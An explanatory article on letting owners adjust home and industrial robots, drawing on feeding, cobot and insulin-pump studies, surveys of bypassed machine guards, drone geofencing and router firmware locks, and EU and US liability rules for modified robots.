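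The fixed limit matters because growing trust is weak evidence of safety. A household can easily go a year without seeing a rare fault, and so may relax its settings. Prabhakar and Billard's position paper presents no experiment, so it can't show whether people label movements consistently or whether a personal filter would make them keep using the robot.

Comments from people who worked beside an industrial arm suggest that trust and safety are only loosely connected. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), three participants said they trusted a robot that adapted to them more than one that didn't. One of them felt safer because the adaptation showed that the programmer had considered their safety. The adaptation would be just as reassuring in this way if it did nothing to prevent a collision. One participant liked the predictability of the robot that didn't adapt, whose speed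 and path stayed constant, but another found the adaptive robot more predictable.

### Experts stand closer

In *Studies on the impact of operator-designed cobot's behaviors for industrial use-cases*, Pantano (2024) looked at what people choose when they arrange a shared task themselves. In his first experiment, a worker and a robot arm together built a stack of fragile parts and separators. Each participant did the task once with preset positions for the parts and once with positions they chose. Pantano analyzed the results of 16 people.

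Choosing the positions made people feel freer. Their agreement that the system let them use their own initiative rose from 69 to 86 percent of the maximum score. But their posture didn't improve. On the standard scale Pantano used, which gives higher scores to more harmful postures, the average was 5.74 with the preset positions and 5.78 with the chosen ones, a negligible difference. The time taken hardly changed either. This may be partly because the low table forced everyone to bend their elbows awkwardly and nobody had told participants what to aim for.

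Some users knowingly chose a worse position. A recurring explanation for placing parts near the robot was that it saved time, "although this leads to a bad position for me." Their preference was real, but it probably wasn't good for their backs.

Pantano then raised some of the part positions and tested 12 men, half of whom had experience with robots. They repeated the task five times and could choose among four layouts, two near themselves and two near the robot. He asked them to find the most efficient layout for the human and robot as a team. In the first round, 11 chose a layout near themselves, which was better for their posture. By the fifth round, four had chosen layouts near the robot, because practice had made them more willing to strain themselves for the task.

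Pantano reports that the experts' choices could endanger their posture, mainly because they worked about twice as close to the robot as the non-experts, whose choices posed no such danger. The participants were few and all men, so the result may not hold elsewhere. But it is a reason not to assume that beginners are more reckless, since someone who understands a robot may feel comfortable taking risks that a newcomer would avoid.

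However, a user who keeps a distance from a robot may still program an unsafe movement. When non-experts taught the arm a path by moving a handheld sensor, their paths required 5 percent more separation between person and robot. If an integrator had marked a safety line exactly 1 m away, such a path would require moving it to 1.05 m. A colleague on the next shift would trust the old line, even if the person who taught the path stood well back.

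Robot experts may also lack skill in arranging work for a person and a robot to do together. Schoen (2023), in *Representations, Tools and Interfaces for Improving Expert Design of Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, says many automation experts have no training in designing such interactions. He thinks this is partly why collaborative robots so often work alone.

### Programs that almost work

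Writing a program gives users more freedom than choosing a layout, and more ways to make mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of a Rapid Programming System for Service Robots*, Huang, Lau and Cakmak tested a programming tool for Relay, a hotel delivery robot made by Savioke. Users build a program by snapping together colored blocks on a screen. Each block is a command such as "go to this place", "show this message" or "open the lid".

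Nine Savioke employees who weren't software engineers and nine experienced programmers from outside the company took a 45-minute tutorial. The researchers then asked each of them to write three programs: one to make the robot tour the lobby, one to make it collect items from a guest's room, and one to make it greet guests and recharge when its battery ran low. The employees completed 46 percent of their programs with no more than minor errors, compared with 77 percent for the outside programmers.

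The table shows some of the major errors. The second column gives their likely effect.

| Error | What the robot would do | Employees | Outside programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the lobby tour a limited number of times | Stop touring after a while | 4 | 0 |
| Joined "Room" and the number incorrectly | Fail to find the guest's room | 2 | 0 |
| Didn't keep checking the battery before recharging | Perhaps miss the moment to recharge | 3 | 0 |
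| Used the wrong command for docking | Stop in front of the charger | 2 | 2 |

The employees rated the tool an average of 4.7 out of 7 for ease, although more than half of their programs contained a major error. A user's impression that programming went well is therefore a poor test of whether the program is correct.

Huang and colleagues considered even the major errors easy to fix, and noted that participants had little time and no reward for getting the programs right. None of the errors in the table would make Relay hit anyone, partly because the blocks left movement to the robot's own navigation system. But a robot that fails to arrive can still do harm if it is carrying someone's medicine, and a filter on speed and distance wouldn't detect the failure.

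Two other uses of the tool show what can happen when customers combine tested commands in new ways. A Savioke employee wrote a program that drove a robot around the office continuously, stopping only to charge. After several hours the robot began to behave oddly because it had trouble storing its records, a fault that shorter hotel trips had never revealed. At a trade show, crowds gathered around the robots and made them stop. The researchers list the inability to customize navigation as a limitation and suggest that the robot could have made more progress by slowly pushing through, though that setting might have put a visitor with a walking stick at risk.

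### What 22 meals can't show

These studies provide fairly good evidence that adjustment makes robots more comfortable and fits them to bodies and rooms that the designer didn't foresee. They provide much less evidence about injuries. Apart from practice sessions, the two larger feeding projects covered 22 meals. If a feeding robot injured its user once in every 1,000 meals, 22 meals would pass without an injury about 98 percent of the time, but a person who ate three meals a day with the robot could expect roughly one injury a year.

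Researchers were also present at the meals, which made them safer than ordinary use would be. In the FEAST study an experimenter had an emergency stop button, and in the ten-meal study a researcher monitored the software. Neither study could show what happens after several months, when the user may have forgotten many of the settings and a new caregiver may have moved the table.

In the feeding studies, bystanders appear mainly as the user's companions. One FEAST user asked for the arm to retract after each bite so that it wouldn't block the user's view of a companion, who also benefited. But researchers rarely examine whether a setting that suits the user makes the robot more dangerous to a caregiver leaning across the table. They also haven't established how often ordinary owners change the defaults. Participants in the feeding studies may not be typical, since they had agreed to test a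 robot and some had helped design it.

### A longer record from insulin pumps

The best long-term record of people adjusting a machine that acts on the body comes from type 1 diabetes. People with this disease make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the body over years and can cause a dangerous buildup of acid within days, while too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours.

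Since about 2015, some patients with diabetes have connected commercial glucose sensors and insulin pumps with free software that they write and share. The sensor usually sends a reading every five minutes. After each one, the software predicts where the patient's blood sugar is heading and raises or lowers the pump's background rate of insulin. Patients can change the target blood sugar level and the numbers that describe how strongly insulin and food affect them.

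The software also limits the dose. OpenAPS, one of the first such systems, uses the lowest of three ceilings on the background rate by default: a maximum that the user sets, three times the highest rate in her daily schedule, and four times the rate scheduled for that moment. Suppose her own maximum is 3 units an hour, her highest scheduled rate is 1.2 and her current scheduled rate is 1. The ceiling is

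min(3, 3 × 1.2, 4 × 1) = 3 units an hour.

Another limit applies to the extra insulin already active in her body. Each change to the background rate also expires, typically after half an hour, so the pump returns to its ordinary schedule if the software crashes. A robot holding a hot pan has no equally simple state to return to. AndroidAPS, a related system, requires new users to complete a series of stages before it adjusts insulin automatically. But because the code is open, a determined user can change the limits as well as the settings.

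*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) reports the results of CREATE, a randomized trial of a version of AndroidAPS in New Zealand. The researchers assigned 44 people to the automated system and 53 to a pump and sensor without automation. Participants were 7 to 70 years old, and the trial lasted 24 weeks. The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar stayed in the recommended range.

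| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor only | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the automated system added 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or a dangerous buildup of acid.

This is much stronger evidence than any of the robot studies provide, because the trial compared randomly assigned groups over months and counted serious harm. But the researchers supplied a working system, so the trial tested the software more than the judgment of people who build and retune their own. And 44 people over 24 weeks is only about 20 years of use, too little to rule out rare accidents. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorized combinations of devices after one person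 received too much insulin and needed medical treatment. The glucose values in that case had come from an unauthorized program.

In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over. The nonprofit Tidepool had developed it from one of the patients' own systems. Users can still adjust their treatment settings, but only within minimum and maximum values that Tidepool built in and the FDA reviewed.

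The record is only partly encouraging for robots. A wrong insulin setting mostly endangers the person who chose it, and people have the strongest claim to decide for themselves when the risk is mostly their own. There are exceptions, such as a user who faints while driving or a parent who sets a child's pump, but a home robot puts other people at risk whenever it crosses a room they are in.

People who build their own insulin systems are also unusually motivated. They have managed a dangerous disease every day, often for years, and many learn from others who use the same software. Someone who buys a robot to do the laundry is unlikely to study its settings as closely.

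The insulin user also finds out quickly whether a change was a mistake, because her sensor takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day. But someone whose robot now passes 10 cm closer to a toddler notices only that the laundry gets done sooner. Makers could give owners some of the same feedback by recording near misses and showing whether they became more common after a change.

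## Do locks hold, and what happens when they are removed?

An owner who sees near misses becoming more common may slow her robot down. But a limit that protects a toddler has to hold even when the owner is in a hurry and finds it a nuisance. Factories have decades of experience with this problem, because workers often bypass the devices meant to protect them.

### Twelve minutes to bypass a guard

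Many machine tools won't run unless a protective door is closed. In 2006, what is now DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's statutory accident insurers, published a study of how often people in metalworking companies bypass such devices. The study drew on 940 questionnaires, about 65 percent from inspectors and safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that nearly 37 percent of protective devices were disabled, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, 2006). These are informed guesses, since nobody counted the devices. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

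The study also covered 202 actual cases of bypassing that inspectors found or employees reported. The average bypass took about 12 minutes, and about three quarters required no special tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly new. The sample probably underrepresents software changes, which are harder to spot than a missing switch.

About a quarter of the operators said the bypass let them work faster or produce more. Others wanted to see the workpiece or clear faults more quickly, and only 3 percent saw bypassing as a sporting challenge. About 9 percent said they couldn't do the job without the bypass. This was often a fair complaint, since 30 to 40 percent of the machines with a bypass for automatic running or for setting up offered no safe way to do the task with the protection working.

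Many bypasses outlasted the task that prompted them. Respondents thought operators could quickly reverse 90 percent of them, yet 69 percent of the bypasses made for a particular task stayed in place during automatic running. Operators also got used to the danger. They rated it 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors rated it 4.2. According to the researchers, this is because each uneventful day makes the bypass seem safer.

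Employers tolerated the bypass in almost 60 percent of cases. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to do it, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or key.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a follow-up survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a bypassed safeguard, rising to 39.6 percent in wood and metalworking. The earlier survey counted protective devices rather than machines, so the two sets of figures don't show whether bypassing has declined, though 57 percent of respondents believed it had. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) uses the same survey to attribute about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing.

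In the follow-up, about 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as doors. Only 15 percent said this of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in and generally hinder work less. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) draws the lesson for designers that a guard that obstructs people's work gives them an incentive to defeat it.

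A home robot that froze whenever anyone came within a meter would have the same flaw. It couldn't feed its user or let her guide its arm through a new task, so she would soon look for a way to switch off its proximity sensor.

### Removing the motive first

ISO 14119, the international standard for devices that stop a machine when its guard is open, builds this lesson into the design process. The final draft of the current edition, which ISO published in September 2024, defines "defeat" to include any bypass a designer could reasonably foresee, whether done by hand or with objects such as coins, tape, screwdrivers or a spare part. A designer therefore can't dismiss a bypass as misuse just because the manual forbids it.

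Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a company that sells such devices, explains the procedure in the previous edition:

1. The designer installs the device properly and chooses a suitable type.
2. The designer asks whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it.
3. If so, the designer tries to remove the reason, for example by adding a special mode for setting up, finding faults or watching the process.
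4. Only if a reason remains does the designer have to make the device harder to defeat.

Designers can make a device harder to defeat by giving each door a coded part that its switch recognizes, so that a part from another door won't work. The draft calls the coding high-level if it has more than 1,000 variations. But Fortress Safety warns that if designers only make defeat harder, the problem moves elsewhere.

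*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist of 72 incentives to bypass a safeguard. Safety staff tried out the checklist at four companies. At one company, a robot stopped when someone opened the enclosure around it. The staff rated the probability of bypassing this safeguard as "high" when someone was teaching the robot a movement, which is easier to do from close by.

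A home robot could offer a teaching mode that allows contact but keeps speed and force very low. The mode should also expire automatically, as temporary settings on an insulin pump do, because the German cases suggest that many people will forget to switch it off.

### Unitree's locked and open models

The Chinese maker Unitree has sold its Go2 robot dog and G1 humanoid in basic versions and more expensive "EDU" versions, which it aims at researchers and universities. Only the EDU versions support control programs written by their owners. Owners have unlocked some of the cheaper models.

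The lock mainly protects Unitree's revenue from the open models and has little to do with danger. The EDU robots are at least as strong as the basic ones, and a buyer can avoid the lock by paying more, without training or a risk assessment of the room. As a side effect, the lock may also stop some beginners from writing a program that makes a robot fall on someone.

Such a lock can even make a robot less safe if the limits on speed and force also depend on it. A student who only wants her robot to wave differently then has a reason to break the lock, and may disable the speed limit in doing so. She resembles the machine operator who wants to see the workpiece, but the maker could remove her motive by letting every customer program harmless gestures.

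### DJI turns its no-fly zones into warnings

A maker can also remove its own lock. From 2013, the Chinese drone maker DJI used geofencing, software that compares a drone's position with a map and keeps the drone out of restricted areas, such as those around airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from January 13 its US apps would show these areas as "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots now get an alert but can fly on.

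DJI gave several reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than a decade they had not required geofencing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on other measures, including Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone. DJI's zones also didn't always match the FAA's map. A pilot with instant FAA approval might still have to wait for a DJI employee to review a request, which could delay rescue services. DJI added that similar changes in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk, but it gave no figures.

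The objections to removing geofencing concerned careless pilots more than malicious ones. Engadget reported that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety, and that he worried about pilots who don't know the restrictions. Pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, so these drones lost geofencing and may not be traceable either. The Independent (2025) reported that experts wanted the FAA to consider making geofencing compulsory for all manufacturers.

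Both sides had a reasonable case, but DJI could also have kept the barrier and let an FAA approval open it automatically. Authorized pilots would have had no delay, and the software would still have stopped anyone who flew toward a runway by mistake. For a care robot, a medicine cabinet could similarly stay off limits until a nurse approves a particular dose.

### What has happened since

The available data can't show whether removing the barrier made flying more dangerous. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives these figures for reported sightings:

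| Quarter | Sightings near US airports |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 617 |
| July to September 2025 | 532 |
| October to December 2025 | 304 |
| January to March 2026 | 320 |
| April to June 2026 | 601 |

The near doubling in 2026 looks seasonal, since the total for April to June was slightly lower than a year earlier. Every quarter in the table falls after DJI's change. The only earlier figure Magill gives, 382 for the last quarter of 2019, is higher than the 304 for the same months of 2025, but too much else changed in six years for the comparison to mean much. The Debrief described a sharp rise in dangerous incursions in early 2025, which fits the critics' fears but doesn't show that removing the barrier caused the rise.

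Sightings are also unreliable. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage to the plane. A better-documented collision, in which a small DJI drone damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, happened shortly before geofencing ended, so the change can't explain it.

Sensors that pick up Remote ID signals provide firmer data. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by university researchers for the FAA, raised concerns about protected airspace after the end of DJI's geofencing, but its measurements came from before the change. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports that in the follow-up study, 58 percent of flights in areas covered by the FAA's altitude maps exceeded the limits there. The site's writer links this to the loss of geofencing, which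 is possible, but the article gives no comparable figure from before the change, and DJI's old zones didn't always follow the FAA's map.

The same study found that DJI had made more than 96 percent of the drones detected, so there were hardly any others to compare them with. Europe would allow a better test because DJI made the change there in stages. It began with Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, followed by Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could check whether incursions rose in each group when DJI removed the barrier.

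For now, the United States relies more on punishing pilots after the flight. FAA (2025) puts the maximum fine at $75,000 per violation and lists fines for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. The agency receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month. A pilot who ignores the warning therefore has a good chance of escaping a fine, and the threat of a fine won't deter those who don't understand the warning.

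DJI's barrier was voluntary, so the company could remove it from drones that people already owned. Likewise, if a family buys a robot because it can't enter the nursery, a later update could remove that limit unless a law or contract requires the maker to keep it.

### Locking only the radio

Another dispute, over Wi-Fi routers, shows how a regulator can protect a limit while leaving owners free to change everything else. Many routers can run firmware (the software built into a device) from someone other than the manufacturer. Hobbyists and researchers install it to add functions or fix security flaws after the manufacturer stops issuing updates. But some routers share radio frequencies with airport weather radar and can interfere with it if they transmit on the wrong channel or with too much power.

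The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required manufacturers to prevent software changes from taking a router's radio outside its authorized limits. In guidance from March 2015, the FCC asked them to explain how they would keep third-party firmware off their devices, and named a popular program, DD-WRT. Users feared that manufacturers would lock the entire router. That November the FCC rewrote the guidance and explained that it wanted to protect the radio limits, not ban open firmware.

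Manufacturers still had an incentive to lock everything after the clarification, because that was cheaper than separating the radio from the rest. In 2016 TP-Link began to block third-party firmware on routers for the US market, while Linksys kept some of its models open by storing the radio limits separately.

In August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement with the FCC. Its own software, not hobbyists' firmware, had let users choose a country setting that raised the radio's power above the US limit. The company also agreed to look for ways to allow third-party firmware on its routers while keeping the radio within the rules.

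A robot maker could do the same with a separate controller for speed and force. The student could then change how her robot waves, but couldn't make it swing its arm faster than the controller allows. But many of a robot's dangers, such as handing bleach to a child, can't be prevented by limiting a few numbers, as a radio's can. A longer gripper can also make the old limits unsafe, because its tip moves faster than the original hand at the same joint speed.

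### Comparing four means of enforcement

Makers can enforce limits in at least four ways. They can build physical limits into the robot, such as weak motors or a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. They can require signed software, so that the robot runs only programs with a digital signature made with the maker's secret key. They can disable a function, or the whole robot, over the internet. Or they can forbid certain uses in a contract.

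| Means | What it stops | Cost to honest users | If the maker disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Any command beyond what the hardware can do | A robot too weak or slow for some useful jobs | The limits remain |
| Signed software | Programs the maker hasn't approved | No programs of their own, and sometimes no independent repair | The lock remains, but nobody can approve a security fix |
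| Remote disabling | Hazards found after sale, on robots that are online | Sudden loss of a robot they may depend on | Nobody can stop a dangerous robot, and one that needs the maker's server may stop working |
| Contract terms | Uses by people who have read the terms and have something to lose | Harmless uses forbidden by broad wording | Usually nobody enforces them |

Physical limits are the most dependable of the four, but they restrict every task equally. A robot too weak to crush a hand may also be too weak to help someone up from the floor. These limits also don't cover what the owner adds, such as a blade held by a low-force arm.

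Signing software protects a limit only if the approved program is sound. It wouldn't have stopped TP-Link's country setting or Tesla's rolling stop, which were part of the makers' own software. Signing also doesn't prevent a user from choosing a bad value in a menu, even if the menu has a password. And if the secret signing key leaks, every robot that relies on it becomes vulnerable.

Remote disabling is the only one of the four that can correct a mistake after thousands of robots have reached people's homes, as Tesla's update did with the rolling stop. It is also the easiest to abuse. A maker could switch off a robot over a billing dispute, or an intruder could switch off a whole fleet. Someone who eats with a robot arm would go hungry until a caregiver arrived. Disabling only the faulty function or reducing the robot's speed would usually be safer.

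Contract terms cost little and work best on businesses. A care home that has promised not to change its robots' speed limits could lose its insurance or its supplier if it does. 1X can also tell its customers to use NEO only at home, but someone who buys the robot secondhand may never have seen that rule, and the rule doesn't physically keep the robot out of a workshop.

Most operators in the German cases wanted to finish a job and could defeat the device in minutes with whatever was at hand. They weren't determined experts, so a lock that takes days to break would probably stop most people like them, provided they also had a permitted way to do the job. If someone still breaks it, the robot could detect that its safety controller is missing or altered and move only at very low speed. In DGUV's follow-up survey, 72 percent of respondents favored intelligent safeguards, including controls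 that detect a bypass.

Makers can also design signed software so that it can still be repaired after they close. If one secret key protects the whole robot, releasing that key lets owners repair the software but also remove the speed limit. A maker could instead use two keys and leave both with an independent body. If the company failed, that body could publish the key for the voice, the chores and the app, and keep the safety controller's key so that it could still approve a repair to the brakes.

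## Who is responsible after a user has changed the robot?

An owner who controls her robot's chores and app can change most of what it does. If the robot then breaks a visitor's wrist, the visitor could blame the maker, the author of the new software or the owner. Liability rules also affect which changes makers will allow, because a company that expects to pay for harm caused by its customers' changes has a reason to forbid them.

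Two European laws are about to change who is responsible after a user modifies a robot. The Machinery Regulation sets the safety requirements a machine must meet before anyone sells or uses it. The Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. In the United States, state courts have worked out most of the rules case by case.

### When a change makes someone the maker

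The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. According to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), the EU was still considering a further amendment in June 2026, but the amendment's title refers to digitalisation and common specifications, not the starting date.

The regulation gives a manufacturer's duties to anyone who carries out a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change after sale that meets three conditions. First, the change is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". Second, it affects safety "by creating a new hazard, or by increasing an existing risk". Third, the machine now needs either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the safety control system, or additional measures to keep it stable and strong.

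Suppose a care home installs software that doubles the speed of its delivery robot. If the robot now needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controller, the change is substantial under the Machinery Regulation. The care home must then assess the robot's safety again and declare, on its own responsibility, that the robot meets the requirements. The regulation's recitals explain that ordinary repairs don't count as substantial changes.

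The third condition leaves out some dangerous changes. A robot given a skill for handing out pills could kill someone by mixing them up. No guard or counterweight would prevent that mistake, so the definition, read literally, might not cover the change.

Under an exemption for private owners, a non-professional user who substantially modifies his or her own machine for his or her own use "shall not be considered to be a manufacturer". The exemption may not cover someone who rents a robot, since it refers to the user's own machine. It removes only the duties of a manufacturer, so an injured visitor can still sue the owner under other laws.

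The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, such as a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A robot vacuum cleaner easily fits that description, but a humanoid that cleans, lifts, carries and opens the front door is harder to classify.

### Robots that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term it doesn't define. The term clearly covers a robot that learns in its owner's home, but perhaps not one whose model stopped learning before it left the factory.

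The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the robot's behavior evolves in the intended way. The control system must not let the robot act "beyond its defined task and movement space", a requirement that is hard to meet for a robot sold as able to do almost anything. People must also be able to correct the robot at all times.

For all machines, the maker sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Under the regulation, operators include anyone who installs, adjusts or repairs a machine, so an end user who changes its settings is an operator. This is close to the second position, which lets users adjust a robot within tested limits.

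If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, the maker must involve an outside body in certifying it. A policy that only folds towels doesn't trigger this requirement. Makers therefore have a financial reason to put the robot's speed limit in a simple, separate controller.

### Who pays for a defect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people would foreseeably use the product and how any ability to learn after sale affects it.

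The directive covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. A robot placed on the market on or before that date stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone in 2030.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product. It also limits the old defense that the defect probably arose after the sale. A maker can no longer use this defense if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes authorizing a change and being able to send updates. A company that can update its robots' software may therefore remain liable for it for years. DataGuidance, a legal research service, explains that the same principles apply when an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies a product.

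Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, is liable as its maker. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and changes the hazard or increases the risk. Unlike the threshold for machinery, this test doesn't depend on whether the product needs a new guard. A pill-dispensing skill could therefore be a substantial modification of a robot that counts as a household appliance, but not of a similar robot that counts as machinery.

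National governments have until December 9, 2026, to turn the directive into law. If a country is late, an injured person there can't use the directive itself to sue a private company. Governments have little room to vary the rules, but they can decide whether to hold makers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. Finland and Luxembourg held makers liable for such defects under the old directive. The choice matters for learned policies, whose failures can be very hard to predict.

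### What the AI Act now adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI that protects people from a machine. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of these rules from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, makers in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

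In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognize a person, and no record shows why. They point out that makers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

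The complaint is partly fair, because much depends on what the Commission writes. But the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products until August 2028, so the rules for machinery would have been delayed anyway. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require new machines with self-evolving behavior to record safety decisions. This would help the forklift driver only if the brake counts as self-evolving.

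The Omnibus is also meant to narrow the AI Act's definition of a "safety component". Its recitals exclude AI intended solely for convenience or automation, which might include the model that drives a home robot. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so the model might still count as a safety component.

### Alteration, misuse and warnings in the United States

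American courts generally expect a maker to design for foreseeable misuse, so a prohibition in the manual is a weak defense if the misuse is common. Courts are more lenient toward the maker when someone has altered the product after sale.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its guard. New York's highest court ruled that the maker wasn't liable, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. Courts in many other states ask whether the maker could have foreseen the alteration. Under that test, the German figures on how often factories bypass guards would weaken a maker's claim that it couldn't have foreseen the change.

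In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the New York court held that a maker may have a duty to warn people not to use a machine without its guard, even if removing the guard rules out a claim about the design. A grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old employee lost his hand. The jury assigned 5 percent of the two companies' liability to the maker and 95 percent to the store.

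The duty to warn can also continue after a sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law, supports such a duty when the risk is substantial and the seller can identify and reach people who are probably unaware of it. Owners of a connected robot are easy to identify and reach. If a maker's own data shows that hundreds of them have disabled a speed limit, the maker might have to warn them.

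### One robot, three changes

Suppose Nora buys a home robot in February 2027 and raises its speed setting from 0.5 m/s to the maximum of 0.8 m/s. The robot comes around a corner, hits her guest Sam and breaks his wrist.

In Europe, the maker is probably liable if the robot wasn't reasonably safe around guests at 0.8 m/s. Nora's choice of that speed doesn't excuse the maker, because the maker offered the setting. Drivers' opt-ins didn't excuse Tesla's rolling-stop feature either. Nora may also have been careless, perhaps by ignoring a warning to slow the robot down at parties. Under the Product Liability Directive, her carelessness wouldn't reduce what the maker owes Sam. If Nora had been hurt, a court could have reduced her compensation because of her fault.

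If the robot had no defect, Sam would have to rely on other national law. In France he could hold Nora responsible as the robot's keeper without proving she was careless, while in Germany he would generally have to prove fault.

In the United States, Sam would argue that the robot should have slowed down at corners or that the maker should have warned Nora. Many states would divide the damages by fault, so he might have to collect part of the money from Nora or her insurer.

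Nora then installs another company's dishwasher-loading skill. The developer tested the skill only with plastic plates. The robot crushes a china plate, and a shard cuts Sam's arm.

Under the directive, the skill is a product, so its developer is probably liable. If Nora got it from the robot maker's own store, the maker authorized it and is probably liable too. Sam could then claim the full amount from either company. If Nora downloaded it from the developer's website, the maker has a better defense, because under a recital to the directive, merely making it technically possible to add a component doesn't count as consenting to it. But the maker could still be liable if the robot's own grip limit should have prevented the accident.

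The directive would not cover a hobbyist who gave the skill away as open-source software, outside any business. Sam would then have to show that the hobbyist or Nora was careless, or that the robot was defective. U.S. courts have disagreed about whether software sold separately is a product. Either way, Sam could sue the developer for negligence, and he could sue the maker too if it should have expected badly tested skills and failed to contain them.

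Finally, Nora replaces the control software with a program that has no speed limit, and the robot knocks Sam down the stairs. In Europe, responsibility now depends largely on who made the change. The table applies if the robot counts as machinery and the modification is substantial.

| Who replaced the software | Duties under the Machinery Regulation | Position under the Product Liability Directive |
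|---|---|---|
| Nora, for her own home | None of the maker's duties | Not treated as the maker, though Sam can sue her under other national law |
| A repair shop, for payment | The maker's duties | Probably liable as the maker |
| A care home, for its own robot | The maker's duties | Probably liable as the maker |
| The robot's maker, through an update | Already the maker | Remains liable |

If a business sold the replacement program, that business could be liable for a defect in it. The original maker can probably defend itself by showing that its robot was safe until Nora changed it. But if a faulty brake also contributed to the fall, the maker could owe Sam the full amount despite what Nora did.

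An American court would probably reach a similar result, with Nora as the main defendant and the maker citing the alteration as its defense. Sam could still argue that the maker should have warned owners about removing the limit. New York courts also make an exception to this defense when a maker deliberately built a machine to run without its safety feature. A maker is therefore in a stronger position if its robot slows to a crawl when the safety controller is missing than if it continues at full speed.

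### Proving who changed what

Sam needs to know which software was running, how fast the robot was allowed to go and who had chosen that speed. Under European law, once he has shown that his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to his injury, if he shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

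The Machinery Regulation will require machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration. Records of interventions and of each new version of the safety software must remain available for five years after the upload. Machines with self-evolving behavior must keep data on their safety decisions for one year.

Sam may not be able to get or use these records. The five-year and one-year records exist "exclusively" to show regulators that the machine meets the safety requirements, so a maker might argue that he can't use them in court. He has three years to sue after he learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the decision data may be gone after one year. If the robot stores its log only in Nora's house, an order against the maker may produce nothing, because the directive's disclosure rules cover only the two sides in the case, Sam and the maker.

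A maker will also want a record of consent that shows Nora saw a warning before she raised the speed. The record could help the maker if Nora sued over her own injury, but it can't bind Sam, who agreed to nothing. Under the directive, a contract can't exclude the maker's liability, even to Nora.

A maker can prove who set the robot's speed without filming the household, because settings logs take up very little space. Twenty entries a day of 100 bytes each would add up to about 3.7 megabytes in five years, roughly the size of one phone photo. Continuous video at 2 megabits per second would fill almost 22 gigabytes a day.

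Even a small log, though, may show when Nora goes to bed, whether she turned off her fall alert, and which family member gave each order. A controlling partner with the account password could read all of it. The log would also need protection against deletion, since the person who changed a setting may have the strongest reason to erase it.

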